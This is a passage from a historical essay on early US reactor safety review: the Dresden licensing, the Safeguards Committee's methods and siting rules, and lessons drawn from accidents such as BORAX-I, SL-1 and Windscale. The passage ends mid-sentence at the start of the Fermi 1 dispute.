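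The letter shows how specific this kind of review could be without written standards. All 80 of Dresden's control rods depended on one complex hydraulic system for both ordinary movement and emergency shutdown, so the committee considered frequent and thorough checks of it essential. Because the reactor was so large, the committee also wanted neutron detectors inside the core as well as outside. Above half power, at least 32 inside and five outside had to be working. Dresden partly supports Fields's defense of conditional permits, since the reviewers were still examining the design and agreeing limits on it three years after construction began. But they found nothing that would have required them to refuse the finished plant, so Dresden did not test the harder part of the objection.

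The AEC let the reactor start in stages. An order of September 26, 1959, allowed it to run at up to one thermal megawatt. The operating license followed on November 16, four years and seven months after the application. The license capped power at 630 thermal megawatts, but the company needed a further order to go above 315 and had to report on the plant's behavior when it reached that level.

The license also required Commonwealth Edison to get written approval before changing the plant's main design specifications or operating limits. For most other changes, the company had to send the AEC a description and a hazard analysis, and could go ahead if the AEC did not object within fifteen days. Dresden went into regular operation in 1960. A later AEC press release, *Permit Issued for Construction of Second Nuclear Power Plant at Dresden Site*, puts its output at 200 electric megawatts and announces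 a second reactor there with more than three times that output.

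## How did experts judge a reactor that had never run?

The experts who reviewed Dresden used a method that their predecessors had developed on the government's own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the AEC's 1947 panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguard Committee. He later recalled that friends who wanted faster progress called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Most of the designs it reviewed were new, so its members had to decide whether a reactor was safe before anyone had run one like it.

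### Trials on paper

Engineers had usually made new machines safe by trial and error. Teller thought this was intolerable for reactors, and that the trials "had to be on paper", because a single error could do so much harm. In the passage that Mazuzan and Walker quote, he estimated that a manufacturing fault in a car might kill up to ten people and a design fault in an airplane might kill 150, while a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a city's population.

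Teller called the procedure simple. The committee asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst accident it could have and to design safety equipment guaranteed to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one. If they found a plausible accident that went beyond anything the designers had discussed, they judged the analysis inadequate. They did not have to show that their accident was likely, so the burden of proof was on the designers. Teller said that in most cases the discussion led to enough caution that the committee could advise the AEC that the reactor would be sufficiently safe.

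An early case was a small research reactor at North Carolina State College, the first civilian reactor anywhere. NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* describes how the committee asked the college to address a runaway chain reaction, a large release of radioactivity caused by fire, sabotage or an earthquake, and leaks in ordinary use. The college chose a "water boiler", which has its fuel dissolved in water. The chain reaction in this type weakens sharply as it heats up, and its designers thought this made it "student-proof". They also added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage.

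The college needed a decision before it could commit its money, but it did not yet have a complete design. The AEC let construction start once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, but withheld the fuel until the college had answered the rest and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. The AEC set up this two-step approval by contract, and Congress took a very similar process from broadcasting law a year later.

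In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 international conference in Geneva, McCullough, Mills and Teller explained what the committee looked for. All three were members, and Rogers McCullough was by then its chairman. They aimed to reduce the hazards to an "acceptable calculated risk" rather than eliminate them. They considered it a moral obligation to protect people outside the fence, who had no say in the matter, whereas workers accepted the reactor's dangers knowingly.

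They preferred inherently stable reactors to ones that depended on their operators. They joked that only a Maxwell demon, an imaginary creature from physics that defies the laws of heat, could upset a reactor with enough built-in stability, while a gremlin could upset an ordinary one. Since most practical reactors would be ordinary, the paper recommended at least two independent sets of safety instruments, preferably of different types. For a loss of cooling, it suggested a standby system driven by gravity or natural convection, pumps with their own pipes and power supply, or connections through which an emergency crew could force in coolant, much as firefighters would.

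### The engineer who wanted experience

The first engineer on Teller's committee resigned after its first meeting. He cited the pressure of other duties, but he had also told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory. He thought the government's reactors were too new for anyone to establish yet what the safeguards should be.

Steam boilers show what learning from experience had meant in practice. Mazuzan and Walker point out that industry had used boilers and pressure vessels for more than 150 years, but that they became safe and reliable only in the twentieth century. Many accidents in the nineteenth century led cities and states to pass a confusing variety of laws, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not adopt a standard code until 1915. Reactor designers later relied on that code for the vessels that held their cores. But engineers had gained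 the knowledge behind it through decades of accidents, and Teller argued that it would be too dangerous to learn about reactors in the same way.

The engineer's objection still had force, because a committee can only review the accidents that someone thinks of. The committee also knew it lacked data. In 1950 its members worried that a runaway at the Hanford production reactors might be more violent than anyone had assumed. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), they observed that other technologies commonly measured risk as a probability, and said that odds of one in a million would settle their concern. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate the odds but had too little operating experience and computing power to do so.

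Experience grew over the next few years, but little of it came from power plants. By the end of 1956 Americans had built 90 reactors, according to the Atomic Energy Commission, and 73 were operating or licensed. Only nine of the 73 were power reactors, five military and four experimental civilian. Most of the others were research machines or assemblies that ran at almost no power. The Geneva paper attributed the absence of any death from a runaway to luck, and advised operators to be as cautious after ten years of safe running as on the first day.

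The AEC had been unable for more than two years to settle on a program of experimental reactors. According to a history by INL, the government's laboratory in Idaho, the committee also advised building them at a remote location rather than at any existing laboratory. Engineers could then learn by trial and error at a site like the AEC's testing station in Idaho, where a mistake might destroy a reactor without endangering a city. This partly answered the engineer, because once experiments produced results, protecting the public would no longer depend on theory alone.

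### A circle of empty land

For reactors in general, the committee produced a rule about distance. It began with the worst accident it could suppose at a reactor with no containment, in which half the fission products escaped in a cloud. Allowing for the weather and for the time people would need to leave, the members worked out how far away a person would have to be for the dose to be no more than 300 roentgens to the whole body. (The roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure.) The reactor's owner would have to control all the land within that distance, which they called the exclusion area. Mazuzan and Walker date the rule to 1948, though later writers usually cite it from the committee's 1950 report, WASH-3:

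R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. For a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, P is 500,000. Its square root is about 707, and dividing by 100 gives a radius of about 7 miles. Using the square root amounts to assuming that the dose falls with the square of the distance, so a reactor four times as powerful needs twice the radius. The exclusion area therefore grows in proportion to the power, by almost a third of a square mile per thermal megawatt.

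| Thermal power | Radius of exclusion area | Land inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 500 megawatts | 7 miles | 157 square miles |
| 3,000 megawatts | 17 miles | 942 square miles |

Mazuzan and Walker call the rule extremely conservative, which is true of the accident it assumed but much less true of the dose it allowed. Under the rule, someone standing at the boundary could have received 300 roentgens to the whole body, a dose that causes severe radiation sickness and can kill. The rule was a way of limiting a disaster and did not guarantee that the neighbors would be unharmed.

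A "hazard area" surrounded the exclusion area. People could live there, but the committee wanted it to contain no large town or important industrial center. The committee gave no formula for its size because local conditions could make the danger extend much further in one direction than another.

### From distance to containment

The government could easily follow the rule by putting reactors in a desert, but it was unworkable for a utility that wanted to sell electricity to a city. Power lines were expensive, so companies wanted their plants close to their customers. Under the rule, a plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the size of a large modern one, would have needed an empty circle of land nearly as big as Rhode Island.

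A designer who wanted to build closer to populated areas could do little about the reactor's power, because lowering it would also lower the electricity output. It was better to challenge the assumption that half the fission products would escape into the open air. If a sealed building held most of them in, people outside would receive a far smaller dose and the plant would need far less land.

In the early 1950s, General Electric's engineers put a prototype submarine reactor inside a large steel containment at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Argonne soon enclosed a research reactor near Chicago in a gastight concrete building, and Westinghouse included containment in its design for Shippingport. After that, according to Mazuzan and Walker, American designers provided containment for every power reactor except a few remote experiments and some gas-cooled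 types.

The Safeguards Committee supported the change. The Geneva paper admitted that remote sites would often make no economic sense and argued for gastight buildings instead, on the grounds that most reactor accidents would not be very violent outside the reactor's own shielding, so a building had a good chance of surviving one. A day after shutting down, a reactor of 250 thermal megawatts would still contain, by the paper's figures, as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. Even if nobody died, an accident might force people to evacuate a large city or abandon a major watershed.

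Containment greatly reduced the calculated release from a severe accident. In 1960 the AEC's staff and the committee agreed to assume that about 16 percent of a reactor's fission products would reach the containment after such an accident, and that the containment would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day. On those figures, about one part in 6,000 of the fission products would escape on the first day. The old rule had assumed that half would escape.

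The gap between the two figures is so large that containment was clearly the main justification for sites near towns, even though the figures describe different mixtures of elements. Relying on a building instead of seventeen miles of empty land also brought a new risk, because a building can leak or burst. AEC commissioner Willard Libby told Senator Bourke Hickenlooper in 1956 that the agency would be satisfied with a reactor near a densely populated area if its containment would prevent any "significant amount" of radioactive material from escaping. Someone then had to decide what kind of accident the containment must withstand.

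### What made an accident "credible"?

Reviewers judged a reactor by its "maximum credible accident", a compromise between assuming that every barrier would fail and assuming that every safeguard would work. The first assumption would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a city, and the second would have allowed them anywhere. Teller's committee had asked for the worst "plausible mishap", but the committee was already using the newer phrase in its 1957 letter on Dresden. Mazuzan and Walker say that the phrase became popular in 1959 or 1960.

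By then the reviewers had defined the maximum credible accident in general terms, as the single equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most hazardous release of fission products. For a water-cooled reactor, they chose the complete break of a large coolant pipe. The water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and some of the fission products would pass into the containment. The fuel rods and coolant pipes would both fail as barriers, but the reviewers assumed that the containment would hold.

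This gave designers something definite to calculate. They could work out the steam pressure from a broken pipe, for instance, and build the containment to withstand it. But no number separated a credible accident from an incredible one, so classifying an accident was a matter of judgment. *Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues, listed a "maximum credible accident" and a "maximum hypothetical accident" under separate headings.

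In 1958 the committee reviewed a small plant proposed for Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated the dose from an accident in which the core melted completely and released all its radioactive iodine into the containment. A person who stood for eight hours at the edge of the exclusion area, in the path of the leak, would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. (The rem measures the biological effect of a dose.) A few months later Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards branch, said that anything above 200 rems to the thyroid would concern him. The committee and the staff agreed that accepting the applicant's figure might imply a standard that was "much too high". They still recommended the site, provided that the containment met its specified leak rate and the owner acquired more land.

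When the commissioners asked how this compared with earlier decisions, the committee held what Mazuzan and Walker describe as a brainstorming session. One member remarked that the committee had always assumed the maximum credible accident would happen and had never analyzed its probability. The members also discussed whether they could accept serious radiation doses to a limited number of people, such as the 25 who might receive the full dose at Elk River. They reached no conclusion. At a later meeting, Willard Conner of the Hercules Powder Company proposed that "almost everybody in the vicinity" should have a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury. This probably described accurately what the committee had been trying to achieve, but it would have been hard to defend to the people of Elk River.

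Experts also disagreed about the probabilities that might have made the word "credible" less arbitrary. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, warned that the control rods might fail to shut a reactor down after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system. All four American reactor manufacturers replied that this was not credible. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Nobody had enough operating experience to prove any of these figures, but General Electric's differed from the others by a factor of at least ten billion, which shows that the manufacturers' confidence was unreliable.

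Concentrating on one large accident also drew attention away from small ones. A stuck valve or a minor leak seems harmless compared with a broken main pipe, but it can become serious if other equipment fails or the operators misread it. General Electric argued in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents missed small mishaps like these.

The assumption that the containment would hold was safer for small reactors than for large ones. In 1966, while the committee was reviewing much bigger plants at Dresden and at Indian Point, near New York City, experts recognized that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and then break the containment, so the failure of one barrier could cause the next to fail. David Okrent, a committee member who later wrote a history of reactor regulation, called this a revolution in the safety of water-cooled reactors. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak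 Ridge, explained that experts had until then counted on containment to hold everything in, however bad the accident. Now they had to argue that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, and they still had no reliable way to calculate how unlikely.

### How independent were the reviewers?

The AEC created the committee and chose its members. The 1955 Geneva paper by McCullough and colleagues lists fifteen people, including the secretary, and gives the employers of nearly all of them. The group included professors from Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a meteorologist from the Weather Bureau, and a man from the Travelers insurance company. Several came from chemical and explosives companies, which had long experience of dangerous plants. None worked for an electric utility or for General Electric or Westinghouse, the main builders of reactors.

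They were not complete outsiders, however. Mark Mills worked at the Livermore laboratory, which the University of California ran for the AEC. McCullough and another member came from Monsanto, which had offered in 1950 to build reactors of its own. The members also told the Geneva conference that they were very anxious to see nuclear power progress rapidly, and that they were cautious partly because a catastrophe would delay it. This attitude was compatible with strict reviews, but it made them less likely to ask whether a plant was worth building at all.

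The AEC wanted the committee's advice on technical hazards, but not on how to balance safety against the rest of its program, which it decided itself. There was a good case for this, because the commissioners answered to the president and Congress for such choices and the committee did not. The arrangement also spared the committee's members from trading safety against a schedule.

The division became less clear in 1950, when the AEC set up a second panel under McCullough, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems. (The Geneva paper gives the year as 1949.) Its job was to weigh the hazards that Teller's committee identified against nontechnical siting concerns, including property values and surrounding population density. The two panels' work increasingly overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with McCullough as chairman.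 The same people now judged how dangerous a reactor was and helped judge whether its location made the danger acceptable.

The members' time was a more practical limit. Teller's committee held about three full meetings a year, and all the members had other jobs, so they could question a designer's calculations but could hardly repeat them. The full-time staff that the AEC began to hire in 1955 eased the load. But in 1956 and 1957 McCullough ran that staff's hazard reviews while still chairing the committee, so a member who thought the staff had missed something would have had to say so to the man responsible for its work. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had encouraged him to take the staff job, and Monsanto had only lent him to the government. He was a respected expert on reactor safety, and with so few specialists the AEC may not have had a better candidate.

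When members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had doubts, they usually attached conditions or recorded their concerns. In 1957 they reluctantly endorsed a test reactor three miles from Sandusky, Ohio, but suggested that a less populated site would have been better. In 1985 the committee noted that it had written letters of approval, often with caveats, for every licensed plant in the country. That record would not include any project it had discouraged before licensing. Its letters were only advice, and in 1956 the AEC issued a permit for a reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts.

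## What did experiments and early accidents teach the reviewers?

Seven reactors were damaged between 1952 and 1961, and the reviewers could compare these events with the accidents they had imagined. Engineers destroyed one reactor, BORAX-I, on purpose. Five were government-owned, unlicensed reactors that had accidents: NRX in Canada, Windscale in Britain, and EBR-I, the Sodium Reactor Experiment and SL-1 in the United States. Only the Westinghouse Testing Reactor was privately owned and licensed by the AEC, and it was built to test materials, not to make electricity.

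### NRX, 1952

NRX was a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, owned by the Canadian government's atomic energy company. Heavy water slowed its neutrons, and ordinary water cooled its natural uranium fuel. On December 12, 1952, the staff were preparing for experiments at low power and had reduced the cooling of some fuel rods. An operator in the basement opened the wrong valves, which raised several shut-off rods out of the core. While correcting this, the supervisor telephoned the control room and named the wrong button, and his assistant pressed it, raising more rods. The power surged. The operators tried to stop the reactor, but several rods failed to fall, so they drained the heavy water instead.

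Lewis (1953), in *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, blamed both mechanical defects in the rods and operating errors "which alone would not have caused serious trouble". Some of the uranium melted and burst its aluminum covering. About 10,000 curies of fission products ended up in a million gallons of water in the basement. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) Cross (1980), in *The CR Accident in 1952*, thought the brief surge did so much damage only because of the special conditions that day.

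Lewis recommended raising one bank of shut-off rods soon after a shutdown instead of waiting for the next start-up, because only a raised rod can drop into the core and stop a runaway. Canadian designers later made separate, independent shutdown systems a central part of their safety rules. In the United States, members of the Safeguards Committee recommended two independent sets of safety instruments in 1955. Their advice fits the Canadian experience, though they could have reached it without NRX.

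### Destroying BORAX-I, 1954

Before 1952, engineers expected that water boiling in a reactor's core would make the power dangerously unstable. Samuel Untermyer proposed that steam would instead steady the chain reaction, according to an American Nuclear Society account quoted in Lobner's *Remembering the Importance of the Boiling Reactor Experiments (BORAX) Conducted in Idaho*. Argonne built BORAX-I at the AEC's Idaho testing station to find out whether he was right.

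The reactor stood in an open-topped tank, 4 feet wide and about 13 feet high, and its crew controlled it from a trailer half a mile away. It had four ordinary control rods and a fifth in the center that springs could eject downward from the core in less than a quarter of a second. In a typical test, the crew held the reactor at *k* = 1 and a power of about one watt, ejected the central rod and let the power climb.

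As the power rose, the fuel plates heated the water touching them until it boiled. The steam pushed other water out of the core, leaving less water to slow the neutrons, so *k* fell. Argonne calculated that replacing one percent of the core's water with steam lowered *k* by 0.0027. Replacing about 15 percent would therefore cancel an excess of 0.04.

Engineers describe the speed of a runaway by its period, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In 1953 the crew shortened the period step by step to 5 thousandths of a second, starting with water already at boiling point. Steam stopped the rise in power every time. The most violent tests threw water 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates but did not melt them. Milder tests with cold water in 1954 also ended without the use of control rods.

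Argonne was already planning a replacement reactor, so it proposed to end its tests with a destructive one. It discussed the plan with the AEC's reactor development division and the Safeguards Committee. The team wanted just enough heat to begin melting the fuel, and chose a central rod whose removal would raise *k* to about 1.04. They predicted from the earlier cold-water tests that the reactor would release 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 percent of its fuel plates.

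On July 21, 1954, the meteorologist called off the test because the wind was blowing the wrong way. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* (2024) reports that when the guests returned the next day, there was talk of using dynamite to give them something to see if the reactor fizzled. At 8:20 that morning, the crew ejected the control rod. A dark gray column rose some 80 feet, and the explosion threw the rod's 2,200-pound mechanism about 30 feet into the air.

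Dietrich, in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, estimated the energy released at about 135 megawatt-seconds, almost 70 percent more than predicted. That is only about 38 kilowatt-hours, but nearly all of it was released within a few hundredths of a second. Most of the fuel plates melted, and the pressure probably exceeded 10,000 pounds per square inch in a tank designed for 125.

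The steam had acted, but too late to save the reactor. The power rose so fast that *k* had reached only about 1.033 when the shutdown began, with the rod still on its way out. Delayed neutrons arrive too slowly to matter in such a short time, so an excess of roughly 0.025 drove the growth. Each generation of neutrons lasted about 65 millionths of a second, and dividing that by 0.025 gives the measured period of 2.6 thousandths of a second. At that rate, power grows from one watt to ten billion in about 60 thousandths of a second, while the ordinary rods needed about a second to enter the core.

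Heat also takes time to travel from the center of a fuel plate to its surface. In the milder tests, the center was only a few percent hotter than the surface, but Argonne calculated that in the last test it was more than twice as hot. Only heat at the surface could make steam, so the inside of the plate started melting before enough steam had formed.

The radiation results were more encouraging. At half a mile, the dose rate briefly exceeded 0.4 roentgens an hour, then fell to 0.025 within about 30 seconds. Most of the debris landed within a few hundred feet, and Dietrich found no sign that a large share of the fission products had left the area. He warned that the survey was rough. BORAX-I had also run at very low power for most of its life, so it held far fewer long-lived fission products than a power station would.

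For companies that wanted to build boiling water reactors, the milder tests mattered more than the explosion. One member of Argonne's team was on loan from Commonwealth Edison, which applied to build Dresden eight months later. By January 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission was discussing built-in safety under the heading "Temperature as a Brake" in its report to Congress. The tests supported that description within limits. According to INL, the last test showed what engineers later called the threshold effect. A somewhat faster runaway could destroy a reactor that had survived many slower ones, and extrapolating from the slower ones had given little warning of how severe the damage would be.

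### EBR-I, Windscale and the Sodium Reactor Experiment, 1955 to 1959

EBR-I, the Idaho reactor that had produced a token amount of electricity in 1951, was a fast breeder. It used fast neutrons and was meant to make more fuel than it consumed. Its coolant was a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium, so it had no water to act as a brake. Argonne's engineers, who ran it for the AEC, knew that *k* rose under some conditions as the core heated up, and on November 29, 1955, they stopped the coolant flow to study this. When the power began to climb quickly, an operator used the slow control rods instead of the fast shutdown. He corrected the mistake within seconds, but nearly half of the small core melted. Nobody was hurt, and little radioactivity escaped.

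Argonne traced the problem to the fuel rods, which had bent inward as they heated and brought the fuel closer together. A later core with stiffer supports behaved stably. In January 1956, soon after the accident, a group of utilities applied to build a much larger fast breeder near Detroit, and the Safeguards Committee wanted a better explanation of what had happened at EBR-I before it would endorse that plant.

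The most serious radioactive release of the period came from a UK Atomic Energy Authority reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for weapons. Fans blew air through its graphite core, past the uranium fuel, and out through a tall chimney. Energy from neutrons built up in the graphite, and operators periodically released it by heating the core. During one of these heatings in October 1957, fuel caught fire. It burned for about two days before the operators put it out by pumping in water and shutting off the air.

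Filters on the chimney caught some of the radioactive material, but about 20,000 curies of iodine 131 escaped. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, since cows concentrate iodine from grass in their milk. American power reactors had a different design from Windscale's but also contained iodine. The next year, the dose to the thyroid was the main concern in the AEC's review of Elk River. Windscale probably made that concern more pressing, although scientists already knew about iodine from studies of weapons fallout.

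Atomics International, a private contractor, ran the Sodium Reactor Experiment for the AEC in the hills northwest of Los Angeles. The 20-thermal-megawatt reactor used liquid sodium as coolant and graphite to slow its neutrons. In July 1959 an oily fluid used to cool a pump seal leaked into the sodium and broke down into material that clogged some coolant channels. Operators saw unusual temperatures. On July 13 the power rose unexpectedly, and they had to shut the reactor down by hand. They restarted it within hours without finding the cause and ran it intermittently until July 26. When they inspected the core, they found damage in 13 of its 43 fuel elements.

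The contractor held radioactive gas in tanks and released it gradually, and experts still dispute how much escaped. The contractor stopped using the oily fluid and restarted the reactor in 1960. The AEC's licensing staff had no license to suspend, so the contractor and the AEC, as the reactor's owner, made the decisions about restarting.

### An accident under license, 1960

Westinghouse's 60-thermal-megawatt reactor at Waltz Mill, southeast of Pittsburgh, tested materials for other reactors. On April 3, 1960, its operators were trying out a lower flow of cooling water. *The Westinghouse Test Reactor Fuel Melt* describes how they cut the flow from 15,000 gallons a minute to 5,250, lowering the power from 40 megawatts to 30 and then raising it back to 40. At about 8:40 p.m., a fuel element failed and released fission products into the water.

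Westinghouse's *Report of Incident* (1960) records that radiation levels on the site rose and that the operators shut down the reactor and evacuated. A tank 250 feet above the ground kept the cooling system under pressure, and some radioactive gas escaped through it. A building around the reactor could not hold in this gas, because it had already left through the pipes. Westinghouse first estimated that the gas's average concentration over 24 hours was about ten times the level permitted in air at the perimeter.

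The Atomic Energy Commission sent its own investigators, and its *Investigation of Radiation Incident at the Westinghouse Testing Reactor* (1960) found that one fuel element had overheated and been partly destroyed. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, reported no casualties or overexposures from the Westinghouse accident. He thought a flaw in the bond between the fuel and its covering was a possible cause, but nobody could establish this beyond reasonable doubt.

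On June 30 the AEC ordered Westinghouse not to reload or restart the reactor without its written approval, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Hazards Analysis*. The license had not prevented the accident, but it let the regulators, rather than the operator, decide whether the reactor could restart. They had lacked that power at the Sodium Reactor Experiment. The public took little notice. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found 33 years later that it had given the accident four paragraphs on page 2, taken largely from a company press release.

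### SL-1, 1961

SL-1 was a small boiling water reactor at the Idaho testing station, a prototype for Army power plants at remote bases that produced about 3 thermal megawatts. The AEC owned it, and Combustion Engineering ran it under contract with military crews. On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the control rod drives while the reactor was shut down. Two of them were standing on top of it. They had to lift the central rod a few inches by hand to remove a clamp, but someone lifted it about 20 inches, and all three men died.

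The AEC hired General Electric to take the wreck apart. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) estimated that the reactor had reached *k* = 1 when the central rod was out by 16.7 inches. At 20 inches, where investigators found the rod jammed, *k* was about 1.024. They ruled out other causes, including chemical explosives and a hydrogen explosion. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* describes tests in which men of different strengths tried to lift a rod of the same weight in a mock-up. The tests confirmed that a person could have raised the rod fast enough to cause the accident, but could not explain why anyone had.

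The physics was close to that of BORAX-I:

| | BORAX-I | SL-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2.6 thousandths of a second | About 4 thousandths of a second |
| Peak power | 13,000 to 20,000 megawatts | About 19,000 megawatts |
| Energy released | 135 megawatt-seconds | 130 megawatt-seconds |
| Top of the vessel | Open | Heavy bolted lid |
| Nearest people | Half a mile away | On top of the reactor |

General Electric's investigators concluded that in a runaway this fast, steam begins to form about 3 thousandths of a second after the fuel's surface is hot enough to boil water. That delay hardly matters when the period is a tenth of a second, because the power grows by only about 3 percent in that time. SL-1's period was 4 thousandths of a second, so its power more than doubled during the delay. When steam stopped the rise, metal at the center of the hottest plates was starting to vaporize, although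 the surface had not yet melted.

The steam then drove the 7 feet of water above the core upward at about 160 feet per second. The steam was at about 500 pounds per square inch, but the water hit the lid with a pressure of up to 10,000. The impact threw heavy plugs out of the lid, broke the pipes and lifted the vessel about 9 feet. General Electric called this effect "hitherto unexpected" and thought most of the destruction would not have happened in an open vessel. BORAX-I's tank had burst even though it was open, but its runaway was faster and melted most of the core, while in SL-1 about 20 percent of the fuel melted through.

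Steam ended the chain reaction in both reactors, which stopped the power from rising further but did not protect anyone standing nearby. The BORAX team had also controlled how far the rod moved and kept everyone away. At SL-1, moving a single rod could start the reactor, and the maintenance crew had to move that rod as part of their work.

General Electric estimated that about 5 percent of the fission products left the vessel. Most of the contamination stayed inside the building, though the building was not a sealed containment. The catalogue entry for the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* gives a release of about 80 curies of iodine 131, a small fraction of the amount released at Windscale, in an area with few people. The cleanup needed about 475 people because workers could spend only minutes inside. Fewer than 6 percent of them exceeded the recommended radiation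 limits, and the highest exposure was 16 percent over.

### Tests and accidents as evidence

BORAX-I's crew knew where the rod had been, when it moved and how cold the water was, and their instruments recorded the result. After the SL-1 accident, investigators had to work out all of this from wreckage. *Report on the SL-1 Incident* (Nelson, 1961) estimated the energy released at 50 megawatt-seconds or more, and investigators didn't arrive at the figure of 130 until July 1962. They were partly lucky to get that figure, because workers had just put new wires into the core that recorded the neutrons. Investigators never settled the cause of the Westinghouse accident.

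A planned test, however, covers only what its designers chose to study. Argonne wanted to know what steam would do to a runaway reactor. Accidents revealed problems it was not studying: a tired crew, a sticking rod, a telephone mistake and a leaking pump seal. Most of the reactors involved were so unusual that their human and mechanical failures were more relevant to commercial plants than their physics.

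Reviewers had to be careful when applying either kind of evidence to large power stations. BORAX-I and SL-1 used thin metal plates of highly enriched uranium. Commercial fuel was mostly uranium 238, which slows a runaway reaction as the fuel heats, before any steam forms, so commercial reactors were safer against this kind of accident. But they also held far more fission products and produced far more decay heat, and reviewers could learn little from BORAX-I or SL-1 about what a large core would do after losing its coolant.

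### Was licensing purely anticipatory?

The basic system came before all these events. By 1951 the AEC already had its expert committee, distance rule and hazards reports. Eisenhower signed the 1954 Act 39 days after the BORAX-I explosion, but its licensing provisions came from broadcasting law. The AEC's main reactor rule took effect less than three months after the EBR-I accident, but drafts of it existed before the accident.

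Requiring permission in advance was anticipatory, but the standards for granting it came partly from experience, much of it with reactors that needed no license. Reviewers used BORAX-I to judge how a water-cooled reactor might limit its own power, and EBR-I to question the plant near Detroit. The AEC's order to Westinghouse responded directly to an accident. A reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod fully out, a rule engineers often trace to the SL-1 accident. The AEC also issued its site criteria after SL-1, but its staff and the Safeguards Committee had already agreed on important assumptions behind them in 1960.

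That experience also helped make officials confident. Walker writes that the safety record of the AEC's experimental reactors encouraged the belief that engineers could solve the remaining problems. The record was good in that no member of the American public had died, but it gave less reason to trust that people and equipment would behave reliably.

The reviewers were slow to use some of that evidence. Lewis had shown in 1953 that several individually minor faults could combine to wreck a reactor, but in about 1960 the reviewers' maximum credible accident still began with a single failure or error. Shut-off rods had failed to drop at NRX, and Nelson found that SL-1's rods had been performing worse before the accident, though this was not necessarily a cause. In 1969 American manufacturers still dismissed a failure to shut down as not credible. The blocked channels at the Sodium Reactor Experiment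 were also a warning about a hazard that would melt fuel at Fermi 1 in 1966. The experiment's operators had kept the reactor going for almost two weeks with readings they could not explain, and misread instruments also contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

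## What happened when the expert committee objected?

In June 1956 the Safeguards Committee told the AEC that it could not vouch for the safety of a reactor planned near Detroit. About two months later the AEC issued a construction permit to the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), which a group of utilities and other firms had set up to build and own the plant. The dispute over the permit lasted until the Supreme Court decided it in 1961.

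### A reactor that breeds its own fuel

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led the project. The plant, later named Fermi 1, was to generate 100 megawatts of electricity at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo, Ohio.

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, like the AEC's small EBR-I in Idaho. To make more fuel than it consumes, such a reactor needs more than two useful neutrons from each nucleus of fuel it uses up. One splits another nucleus to continue the chain reaction, and a second turns a nucleus of uranium 238 into plutonium, replacing the fuel used up. Fission caused by fast neutrons leaves more neutrons to spare than fission caused by slow ones, so the core contained nothing to slow them down, and a blanket of uranium 238 around it caught those that escaped. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) gives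 the expected yield as about 1.2 times the fissionable material consumed.

Water slows neutrons, so the designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. The designers put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium from the core and the water that made the steam, so that a leak into the water would not involve radioactive sodium.

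The core was a harder problem because its fuel could melt, run together and start a new, more violent chain reaction. When a water-cooled reactor loses its water and melts, the chain reaction generally stops for lack of slow neutrons, but a fast core does not need them. In March 1956 Wayne Jens, a physicist on PRDC's team, described an accident in which the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core. Mazuzan and Walker report that he estimated this would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. He had not yet calculated the energy from another accident, in which some of the fuel melted and collected at the bottom, and the rest of the core fell on top of it.

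The steel shield in PRDC's final plans could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT. That is a tenth of Jens's figure, but his figure included all the energy released, only part of which would have acted as a blast. The experts who later testified thought an explosion as large as 1,000 pounds was unlikely.

### The letter of June 6, 1956

The Safeguards Committee's first reaction was fairly favorable. In April 1955 a three-man subcommittee under Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor of applied physics, was willing to let PRDC build at Lagoona Beach without first running a prototype somewhere remote. The full committee had more doubts that June, because PRDC's safety case rested on calculations that nobody had confirmed by experiment. Then, in November, EBR-I's core partially melted.

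When the committee met on June 3, 1956, nobody had clearly established why *k* had risen as EBR-I heated up. Its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the AEC its conclusions three days later. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that PRDC's reactor would be unsafe. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run it at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. The design went further beyond existing knowledge than any other reactor of similar power that industry had proposed. The committee asked for:

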